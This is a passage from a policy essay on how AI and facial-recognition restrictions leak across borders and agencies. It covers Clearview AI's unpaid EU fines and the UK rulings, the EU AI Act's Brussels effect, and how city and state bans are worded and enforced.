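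The company might face tighter restrictions if it used the software itself, because the Act covers deployers established in the EU. Read literally, the Act could forbid the company to monitor the moods of its own staff in Dubai while letting it sell the same software to another employer there. The ban on live face recognition covers only use, so selling a system to police is lawful even within Europe.

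Amnesty International, which campaigned for an export ban, called this a double standard. Its 2020 report *Out of Control* documented sales to China by European companies. The French company Morpho (now Idemia) won a contract in 2015 to supply face recognition to Shanghai's police, and the Dutch company Noldus sold emotion recognition software to Chinese institutions connected with law enforcement. These sales happened years before the Act, so its bans can't have caused them. Exports would count as leakage only if companies that lost customers in Europe sold more abroad as a result.

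The main practical argument against an export ban is that buyers would go elsewhere. Suppose European companies sell 100 emotion recognition systems a year to foreign employers. If Europe bans the exports and the employers buy 90 similar systems from American or Chinese suppliers, the leakage rate is 90% and only 10 fewer workplaces have the software. European companies would lose the income, and European officials would lose whatever influence they had over how customers used the systems. EU export controls can already require a license for some surveillance technology if a sale risks contributing to serious human rights abuses.

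The leakage argument is strong where many suppliers sell equivalent products, but it doesn't rebut the charge of double standards. If emotion recognition violates workers' dignity in Lyon, it presumably does in Dubai too, and a European company can be wrong to sell it even if a rival would have. The 90 replacements should matter a great deal to people who want to reduce the total amount of surveillance, but they need not to people who mainly object to European companies profiting from it. Export licenses are a reasonable compromise, though they work only if officials learn who the real buyer is. Officials can then refuse the police force most likely to abuse a system and still allow a hospital to buy it.

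### Clearview's unpaid fines

Writing a law that covers foreign companies is much easier than enforcing it. The GDPR covers companies with no office in Europe if they monitor the behavior of people there, but European regulators have been trying to enforce it and its British counterpart against Clearview since 2021. The information on penalties below comes from Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe* and, for the Netherlands, Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025).

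| Country | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | February 2022 | €20 million |
| UK | May 2022 | £7.55 million |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022 | €20 million |
| France, for ignoring its earlier order | May 2023 | €5.2 million |
| Netherlands | September 2024 | €30.5 million |

The five EU penalties add up to €95.7 million. The Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia found that Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025. Six months later, the Austrian privacy group noyb reported that the company had neither challenged the EU decisions in court nor obeyed them.

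Greece struggled to deliver its decision to Clearview. Its foreign ministry sent the papers to the Greek consulate in New York, which recorded in September 2024 that nobody from the company had come to collect them. Clearview has no known assets in the EU to seize, and no treaty requires American courts to collect a European regulator's fine. In 2025, three years after fining Clearview, an Italian regulator was still seeking the US Federal Trade Commission's help to notify the company, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. A Greek official told Solomon, "We don't expect to get the payment," and called the fine a way to "name and shame".

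Clearview says the GDPR doesn't apply to it because it has no offices or customers in the EU. Hoan Ton-That, its former chief executive, also said the company could not delete French residents' data because a photo does not show where someone lives. That is partly true, but Clearview agreed to try such filtering for Illinois. Illinois was a bigger threat to Clearview than the EU because an Illinois judge could enforce an order against an American company.

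Regulators have more power over Clearview's possible customers. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organizations that they could face large penalties for using the service. Solomon found that people in the EU could apparently reach Clearview's tool only through a VPN. If Clearview really has no European customers, European law may have helped keep European police from using it. But Europeans are still in its database, so American police can still search for them.

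The Dutch authority has also investigated whether Clearview's directors are personally liable. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria against the company and its managers. A conviction could matter more than another fine, because managers who never expect to pay a fine might still want to travel to Austria.

None of this is leakage, because Clearview was already in the United States when the regulators acted. In the regulators' view, it is breaking the law. PimEyes, a face search engine open to the public, might be a better example of relocation. It began in Poland and is now believed to be registered in Belize. But it has changed owners, and its reasons for moving are unclear.

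The AI Act may not apply to Clearview, although the company resembles the guidelines' example of illegal scraping. The GDPR covers foreign companies that monitor people in Europe, while the AI Act covers those that supply a system or its output there. A company that scrapes Europeans' faces but sells searches only to American police seems to supply neither in Europe.

### The British rulings

Clearview did challenge the British fine, and the case has tested whether a company can escape privacy law by working for foreign police. In October 2023, a tribunal ruled that the UK's Information Commissioner had no jurisdiction because British privacy law, which derives from the GDPR, excludes activities that were outside the scope of EU law. The tribunal found that Clearview's work for foreign governments was such an activity.

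The Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling in October 2025. According to its summary of *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), the exclusion covers only activities that EU countries kept under their own control when they gave powers to the Union. A private company isn't excluded merely because its customers are foreign police. The judges also interpreted "behavioural monitoring" broadly, to include software that collects and sorts people's data for later use without a human watching. A company can also be covered because its work relates to its customers' monitoring.

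Otherwise, a data company could scrape British faces freely as long as it sold the results only to foreign governments. But the ruling settled only jurisdiction. The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified, and Clearview then got permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

The Court of Appeal heard that appeal from October 19 to 21, 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) relied on Privacy International's account of the issues because Clearview's written argument was not among the published documents. Clearview loses outright if the judges decide it monitors people itself. If they decide only its customers do, they must consider whether Clearview's work is closely enough related to that monitoring, and whether serving foreign states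 exempts it. The court had apparently not ruled by early December.

Clearview also argued that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). That could be an exaggeration, but it follows from the claim that the company can't tell whose faces it holds. If it can't separate British faces from the rest, obeying the order might mean deleting much of the database for every customer. This is an extreme case of what Bradford calls non-divisibility, and it could give a British order worldwide effect. But that would happen only if Clearview obeyed the order, and the company has no presence in the UK, as the law firm DAC Beachcroft points out.

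### The forecast of a Brussels effect

In 2022, while the AI Act was still a proposal, Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI published a forecast, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*. They applied Bradford's conditions for a strict rule to spread and tentatively concluded that parts of the Act would probably change both products and laws outside Europe. They thought the products most likely to change were high-risk systems sold by large American technology firms.

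The rules for those systems still don't apply. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but lawmakers postponed them in July through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The original bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
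| August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of those already in force |
| December 2026 | New bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The delay came partly because the technical standards companies need were not ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standards only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argued that the changes were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. That criticism is partly unfair, because a company can't easily build to a standard that doesn't exist. But the delay weakens the Act's influence abroad, because a company deciding in 2026 whether to redesign its hiring software worldwide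 has good reason to wait in case the duties change again.

The bans went 18 months without enforcement. In a 2026 review, the European Commission noted that the enforcement rules would start only that August and that countries were still choosing the authorities responsible. So the lack of an obvious effect on foreign companies so far is weak evidence of what an enforced ban would do. Even when enforced, these bans are unlikely to change products elsewhere, because a company can comply with the ban on emotion recognition at work, for example, by switching the feature off for European employers.

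General-purpose models are a better candidate for a Brussels effect. A developer usually trains one model for the whole world, so testing it for European regulators also tests the version that Americans use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models in 2025, while Meta refused. But these signatories already had their own safety policies, so it is hard to tell how much the code added.

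Some evidence suggests that the Act has influenced other governments. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems, a category much like the EU's high-risk one, but has no comparable list of banned practices. Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI also resembles the European approach, but the state postponed it in 2025, before it took effect. Lawmakers in both places knew about the EU's proposal, but they might have regulated hiring and lending software without it. These cases fit the 2022 forecast, which was about parts of the Act, much better than they fit the idea that Europe is setting AI rules for the world.

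Companies have also kept AI products out of Europe, which is roughly the opposite of a Brussels effect. Bard, Claude and Meta's face-matching tool for scam ads all reached the EU late, and Apple held back its main AI features there in 2024. The AI Act explains few such delays, though critics of European regulation often cite them. Bard and Meta's tool ran into data protection concerns, while Apple blamed an EU competition law. All four products eventually reached Europe, after delays of months.

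Researchers may be able to test the effects of the newest bans before those of the high-risk rules. Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, one of the July changes listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If foreign websites that offer such systems block European visitors, researchers could look for a rise in VPN searches like the one in Italy in 2023. If the websites ignore the ban, regulators will again have to pursue companies that may have no office or assets in Europe.

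## What separates rules that leak from rules that hold

Enforcement is one reason Clearview AI accepted limits in Illinois but not in Europe. The table lists other differences between the main cases that might explain why some restricted uses moved.

| What the rule restricted | Who could still supply it | Cost of moving | Could the result come back? | Who could detect it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
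| Face searches by police in San Francisco and Austin | Nearby police, a fusion center | An email | Yes, as a name or photo | Hardly anyone outside the agencies | 19 known outside searches, true number unknown |
| Live face alerts to New Orleans police | A private nonprofit | None, since the cameras were already running | Yes, by app, phone or email | Reporters, with effort | Alerts continued, probably illegally |
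| Sharing plate data in Illinois and Washington | Local police with access | A few keystrokes | Yes | Anyone who obtained the search logs | Auditors found violations, and cities changed settings |
| Testing self-driving cars without a permit in California | Uber itself, in Arizona | Trucking 16 cars | Uber didn't need it to | Anyone on the street | The cars left, and two returned within 11 weeks |
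| Robotaxi rides in California | Nobody without state approval | Losing the riders | No | Anyone on the street | Waymo complied and grew |
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI, through a VPN | Minutes, often free | Yes | OpenAI and VPN companies | Some people got around the block, and OpenAI changed the service |
| Carbon emissions in the EU and California | Plants elsewhere | High for factories, low for power contracts | Yes, as goods or electricity | Governments and customs officers | Little measured movement in the EU, possibly a lot in California |
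| Lead in American air | Recyclers in Mexico | Low, since batteries ship cheaply | Yes, as recycled lead | American monitors, but few in Mexico | Battery exports quadrupled |
| Exhaust from new cars sold in California | Carmakers selling in other states | Losing Californian buyers | No | State regulators | Other states copied the rule |
| Face scans without consent in Illinois | The same companies, in other states | Switching off a feature | Rarely | Anyone scanned, who could also sue | Some companies left Illinois out, and two cut back nationally |
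| Face scraping for databases in the EU | Foreign companies such as Clearview | None for a company already abroad | Yes | Regulators, with little power abroad | Unpaid privacy fines, and too early to judge the AI Act |

The table excludes face scans by federal agents in Minneapolis because the city's rule never covered them, so it didn't push them elsewhere.

### Which conditions matter most

Eleven cases are too few for statistical analysis, and most of them became known because something went wrong. But some pairs of cases are alike in most respects, which makes it easier to tell which differences mattered.

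Dependence on local customers is probably the best single predictor of whether a company will obey a local rule. Uber's test cars and Waymo's robotaxis used similar technology in the same state, but only Waymo needed passengers there. A company that needs local customers may still obey by leaving part of the market, as Ring did when it withheld face recognition in Illinois but kept selling doorbells there.

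Battery recyclers and steelmakers both faced limits on how they ran their plants, but the shift to other places was much clearer in recycling, because recyclers could save more by moving and moving cost them less. The cost of moving therefore matters only relative to the savings.

A face match is far easier to move than either product, because an email can carry the photo out and the name back.

License plate searches cross borders just as easily, but they leave a log, while a face search that one agency runs for another may leave no record except an email. Detecting the plate searches in Washington didn't prevent them, but it gave officials a specific problem to fix.

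In several of the leaky cases, the outside supplier was also in place before anyone needed it. Leander's police already had Clearview, Uber was already testing in Arizona, and California companies owned spare plants in other states. Before it votes, a council could therefore learn a lot by asking who runs searches for its police now.

For a police officer, these conditions come down to a simple comparison. Borrowing a search is worthwhile if:

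*b* > *c* + *p* × *s*

Here *b* is the value of the lead, *c* is the effort or expense of getting around the rule, *p* is the chance that someone finds out and *s* is the penalty. For a factory, *c* can be millions of dollars. For an email it is close to zero, so the rule has to deter people through *p* and *s*. If the officer values the lead at 100 points, the effort of emailing is 1 point and the penalty is 1,000, borrowing stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery passes about 10%. If there is no penalty, borrowing is worthwhile even when discovery is certain. San Francisco found out about five requests and announced no punishment for any of them.

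### Where the pollution comparison fails

A steelmaker that pays for carbon can lose customers to a foreign rival even if nobody is trying to avoid the rule. Police departments don't compete for sales, so when Austin banned face searches, a search moved to Leander's police only when someone asked for it or offered it. Police leakage should be easier to stop in this respect, because a city can order its officers not to ask, while a government that prices carbon can't order foreign customers not to buy cheaper steel.

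Extending a rule to more jurisdictions probably helps less with police facial recognition than with steel production. A foreign mill can make only so much steel, but one agency that still subscribes to Clearview can run searches for many cities.

AI uses also differ from carbon emissions in where the harm falls. A ton of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, so 50% leakage cancels half the climate benefit. A test car endangers the people near it, so when Uber moved its cars, some of the risk left San Francisco with them. That might have satisfied a council that cared only about its own residents. When Austin borrows a face search from Leander, the harm still falls in Austin, because Austin's police make the arrest if Leander picks out the wrong man.

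Finally, secret AI use is harder to measure than emissions. Regulators can estimate a power plant's emissions from the fuel it buys, even if its owner lies. But a detective who knows an AI search is forbidden has a reason to leave it out of the report, and so does the officer who helped.

### Banning the purchase, the use, the result or the request

Minneapolis is a good test of how much a rule's wording matters because its police were already using another agency's system. They had used the Hennepin County sheriff's facial recognition software 237 times in five years, according to Biometric Update's *Minneapolis passes restrictions on facial recognition use by local police*. The city banned the practice in February 2021 with *Ordinance No. 2021-006*, which Council Member Steve Fletcher wrote.

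The table shows which kinds of wording would have covered those searches. The second phrase comes from the Maine Legislature's *Facial surveillance* statute and the others from Minneapolis.

| What the rule bans | Operative phrase | Would it cover searches on the county's system? |
|---|---|---|
| Buying | "Acquire, obtain, or retain facial recognition technology" | No |
| Using | "access, request or use a facial surveillance system" | Yes if city officers ran the search, less clearly if a deputy ran it for them |
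| Using the result | "use information obtained from facial recognition technology" | Yes, if there was a match and the officer knew its source |
| Asking a partner | "request" such information | Yes, even if no match came back |

A ban on buying alone would have left all 237 searches lawful. San Francisco's record shows why a city needs both of the rules in the last two rows. None of the five searches its officers requested produced a match, so a ban on using results would not have applied to them. In the 2020 gun case, the police said they had not requested a search, so only a ban on using results would have helped.

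The Minneapolis ordinance still has gaps. It does not cover the sheriff's office, as Minnesota Daily's *Minneapolis City Council unanimously votes yes on facial recognition technology ban* pointed out. It applies to officers who act "intentionally or knowingly", so a deputy could pass on a name without saying how he got it. An officer who later discovers the source must stop using the information and delete it as far as the law allows. The council can add exceptions after a public hearing. City departments may also own products with built-in facial recognition if they can't remove it, don't use it and told the council about it before buying.

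The city clerk must report known violations every year, but relies on departments to supply the information about themselves. The county's records would be a better check, because the sheriff breaks no city rule by helping. If they showed 5 searches a year for Minneapolis police since the ban, such searches would have fallen by about 90%. Few cities have a count from before their ban for this comparison.

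Most of the early bans tried to cover matches made by other organizations in some way. EFF compared 17 bans and found that 12 had no clause letting police use another organization's match to investigate a specific crime. EFF reads Boston's ban as forbidding officers to ask another agency for a search. A councilor's aide said Boston police could have access through other agencies, which may be compatible with EFF's reading if the aide meant matches that police receive without asking.

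### Sending every request through one office

Massachusetts and Maine allow some searches but control who runs them. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 220*, in force since July 2021, police can get a search only by sending "a written request" to the motor vehicle registry, the state police or the FBI. They need a court order unless they are identifying a dead person or responding to an emergency. The order requires "reasonable grounds" to believe the result would be relevant to a criminal investigation or would reduce a substantial risk of harm.

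This blocks several workarounds. In a 2021 survey, Massachusetts agencies reported having used Clearview and Rhode Island's fusion center, among other systems, according to the *Final Report* (2022) of the state's Special Commission to Evaluate Government Use of Facial Recognition Technology. Neither is on the list of permitted offices.

The state must also publish every request. The table comes from the Executive Office of Public Safety and Security's *Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2022) and its reports for 2023 and 2024.

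| Period | Requests to the state police | Searches with a potential match |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 to September 2022 | 8 | 0 |
| September 2022 to October 2023 | 14 | 6 |
| September 2023 to September 2024 | 45 | 14 |

Two requests from September 2023 appear in both of the later reports, so counting them once gives a total of 65 requests in about three years. The New York police department's main unit did about that many analyses a day in 2025.

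The Massachusetts numbers are low, but they don't prove that the law reduced searching. According to *Facial Recognition Searches*, the office's first report under the law, the state police did not separate facial recognition searches to identify strangers from checks for license fraud in 2020, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. Many departments had probably searched very little before the law. Of the 18 agencies that gave the commission a number, 11 had run five searches or fewer, although about 200 local departments never answered the survey.

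The logs contain some evidence that local bans can hold. Eight Massachusetts municipalities, including Boston, Worcester and Springfield, had their own rules by the end of 2021. They have nearly a fifth of the state's residents. If their police had made requests at the same rate as other departments, they would have made about seven of the three dozen municipal requests, but the logs contain none from them. Boston's officers therefore do not seem to have used the state's system to get around the city's ban, though they could have received matches from someone else.

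The state law also has gaps. Police may receive a match from any outside system if no public agency "knowingly solicited" it or helped obtain it in violation of the law, which would allow a volunteered match like the one in San Francisco. Searches under a court order are not limited to serious crimes, and one request in 2024 concerned shoplifting. The law also exempts state police investigations of identity documents. The motor vehicle registry compares nearly 6,000 photos a day with its gallery to catch license fraud and sends about 50 cases a day to the state police, so exempt use is far larger than logged use.

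The commission recommended closing some of these gaps by banning requests to any third party, including federal agencies, unless a law expressly allows them. It also recommended requiring a warrant based on probable cause that the person in the photo had committed a felony. These recommendations were not yet law in January 2025, when a senator filed *An Act to implement the recommendations of the special commission* (2025), following a similar bill in the previous session.

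Maine's law requires probable cause and a serious crime for a face search, except when police are identifying someone who is dead, missing or in danger. Requests within the state go to the Bureau of Motor Vehicles, and most requests to other states or the FBI go through the State Police. A public log names each officer who asked and the databases searched. But the law lets police use "evidence that has been generated from" a face search if it relates to a specific crime. A detective in Maine is not allowed to ask a department in New Hampshire for a match, but could perhaps use one the department sent without being asked.

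### What Maine's log missed

Houlton, a small town in northern Maine, requested no searches from the state in 2024. That year, the access logs of the town's own security cameras recorded 5,266 searches of "profiles", according to The County's *Documents reveal how Houlton has used its controversial surveillance system* (2025). The cameras, made by Verkada, can match a face in new footage to faces already in the system. Police and employees of the recreation and public works departments had access.

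Mark Lipscombe, who owns a local IT business, said every one of those searches used facial recognition. The town admitted that the cameras had the feature but would not say whether anyone had used it, and the access logs don't establish whether anyone did. If Lipscombe is right, town employees ran thousands of facial recognition searches in a year for which the state's log showed none.

That would be a violation rather than leakage, because the town did the searching itself. The case also shows how a restricted tool can come as part of an ordinary purchase. Houlton bought the cameras in 2022, after the law took effect, and maintained that it used them to protect town property. A rule like Minneapolis's, which requires telling the council about built-in facial recognition before buying, would have raised the question much earlier.

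### Covering stores and other private operators

A city can also restrict the businesses that might supply its police. Portland, Oregon, did this in a chapter of its code titled *Prohibit the use of Face Recognition Technologies by Private Entities*. Private entities "shall not use Face Recognition Technologies in Places of Public Accommodation", such as shops, hotels and restaurants.

The lobbying suggests that some businesses wanted to pass matches to police. According to The Markup, the Oregon Bankers Association asked for an exception so that banks could give evidence in robbery cases to police. Amazon, which had never lobbied the city before, spent $12,000 lobbying on the measure.

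Portland's rule does not cover private homes, other governments or businesses that need facial recognition to comply with a law. The text is also unclear about a store that films customers in Portland but has a contractor in another state compare their faces. A court could decide that the store was still using the technology in Portland, but wording like the EU's, which covers results used inside the EU, would cover this case more clearly.

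The evidence on compliance is thin. What seems to be the first lawsuit under the ban accused Jacksons Food Stores of running facial recognition in three of its 33 Portland stores (InfoLawGroup, *Portland's Facial-Recognition Ban Sees its First Lawsuit; Baltimore's Ban Expires*). The complaint, *Norby v Jackson Food Stores*, seeks more than $10 million for a class of customers. Even if the allegations are true, the chain left the software out of the other 30 stores, perhaps because of the ban or perhaps because it never wanted the software there.

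### Remedies

The four laws also differ in what happens when someone breaks them.

| Remedy | Minneapolis | Maine | Massachusetts | Portland, for businesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding evidence | Only in proceedings "under the City's jurisdiction" | In any proceeding before a public official or agency | None in the section | None in the chapter |
| Lawsuits | An order to comply, after 30 days' notice, with no damages | An order to comply, for anyone "injured or aggrieved" | None in the section | At least $1,000 per day of violation, and possibly lawyers' fees |
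| Published records | Yearly report of known violations | Public log of requests | Yearly list of requests | None in the chapter |
| Discipline | Yes, for intentional violations | Yes, up to dismissal | None in the section | Does not apply |

The Minneapolis ordinance seems to fall short of keeping illegally obtained evidence out of court, though EFF cites it as a model for doing so. Criminal trials take place in state courts, which are outside the city's jurisdiction. The ACLU of Northern California's *Model Legislation for a Ban on Facial Recognition* would exclude such evidence from any trial or hearing, but a city may lack the power to impose that rule on a state court. A state legislature is much better placed to do so.

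Even a strong exclusion rule has little effect if nobody mentions the match in court. William Brooks, then police chief in Norwood, Massachusetts, told the commission that a match is like an anonymous tip, which detectives follow up and never mention in testimony. If so, the defense may not know there is anything to exclude. The commission therefore recommended that prosecutors tell defendants when facial recognition had identified them. Disclosure is probably the most useful remedy for borrowed searches, because it informs someone outside the police who has a strong motive to complain.

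Lawsuits work best when there is a system to remove. Lipscombe and two other Houlton residents were prepared to sue over the cameras, and the town settled (The County, *Houlton has 60 days to remove its facial-recognition surveillance system*). By February 2026 it had taken down more than 28 cameras and given up control of 55 (The County, 2026, *Houlton's surveillance cameras are gone, but where is the data?*). Maine's law doesn't offer damages, so the prospect of a court order may have been enough to make the town settle. But residents still didn't know what had happened to the data, and a new lawsuit that September accused the town of withholding information about the cameras (Tomaselli, 2026, *Lawsuit alleges Houlton is still withholding camera information*).

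A court order is much less useful against a single emailed request. In Minneapolis, a resident has to notify the city and wait 30 days for it to correct the violation. By then the search is over, and the city may be able to correct the violation by deleting the match. Damages would still give the city a reason to prevent the next illegal search, and Oakland's ban allows people to recover them if the city illegally searched their faces.

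Published lists have the opposite weakness from Houlton's cameras, because they record the officers who followed the procedure and miss those who didn't. They are more useful when the supplier keeps them, as Flock does, because the borrower can't leave out an entry. Disciplining an officer doesn't require a judge, but it depends on supervisors who may have wanted the lead themselves. Berkeley's protection for whistleblowers helps a little, since a colleague is often the only other person who knows about a borrowed search.

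### Are leaky bans worth having?

Some people dislike leaky bans because they do too little. Burgess, the Pittsburgh councilman, called his city's law window dressing, and Mohammad Tajsar of the ACLU of Southern California told The Markup, "If you create a carve-out for the cops, they will take it." Others see the exceptions as the best part of these laws. Massachusetts governor Charlie Baker pushed for exceptions before signing his state's limits, and after the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol he said such events showed why police needed to keep the technology.

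Burgess's complaint is fair for Pittsburgh, whose police had no software of their own to give up, but less so for Minneapolis, where the ban applied to about 47 searches a year. Whether a ban is symbolic depends on what the police were doing before it and whether its wording covers that.

Baker's argument is a good reason to allow a formal exception rather than a loophole. Massachusetts police can get an emergency search without a court order, and the state publishes a record of it. Austin's officers could have used a similar exception with the city manager's approval, but they emailed Leander instead. A city that wants its police to have access for murders or kidnappings can write that into the rule, along with a log and a trained reviewer, neither of which comes with an unofficial favor.

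Defenders of imperfect bans argue that extra steps reduce searches even when determined officers can get around them. This is plausible. Massachusetts averaged fewer than two requests a month, and slow answers discouraged New Orleans officers from using the official route, though the delays may also have pushed some toward Project NOLA. Neither place has a good count of searches from before its rules, so the size of the effect is unknown.

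The disclosure argument has better support. San Francisco's reporting rule revealed the five requests there, and Houlton's residents could cite a state law when they challenged the cameras. Without those rules, the same searches would have been legal, and the public probably wouldn't have known about them.

It is harder to tell whether local bans build support for wider ones. By June 2020, six Massachusetts communities had bans, and the state passed its own limits that December. But those limits were part of a large police reform law that also banned chokeholds, so the local bans were at most one cause. Supporters in Minneapolis hoped for a statewide ban next. Baltimore, however, let its ban expire, and Virginia and New Orleans replaced theirs with looser rules.

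The Massachusetts commission heard testimony about how bans affected crime, but it had no measurement of the effect. Digital Fourth, a group that had campaigned for several of the bans, told the commission that they had not caused crime waves in Cambridge, Somerville, Brookline or Boston. This is weak evidence, both because it comes from a campaigner and because any effect may be too small to detect. If Minneapolis's ban stopped all 47 searches a year, and 31% of them would have produced a potential match, as in Massachusetts, the police would have lost about 15 leads a year, some of them wrong. In a city with thousands of crimes, normal variation in the crime rate would hide an effect that small.

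A more sensitive test would look only at cases where police had a usable photo of an unknown suspect. Researchers could compare how many of those cases police solved before and after a ban, and make the same comparison over the same period in similar cities without a ban. They would also need to count wrongful arrests, because a search that leads to the wrong person can make a case look solved.
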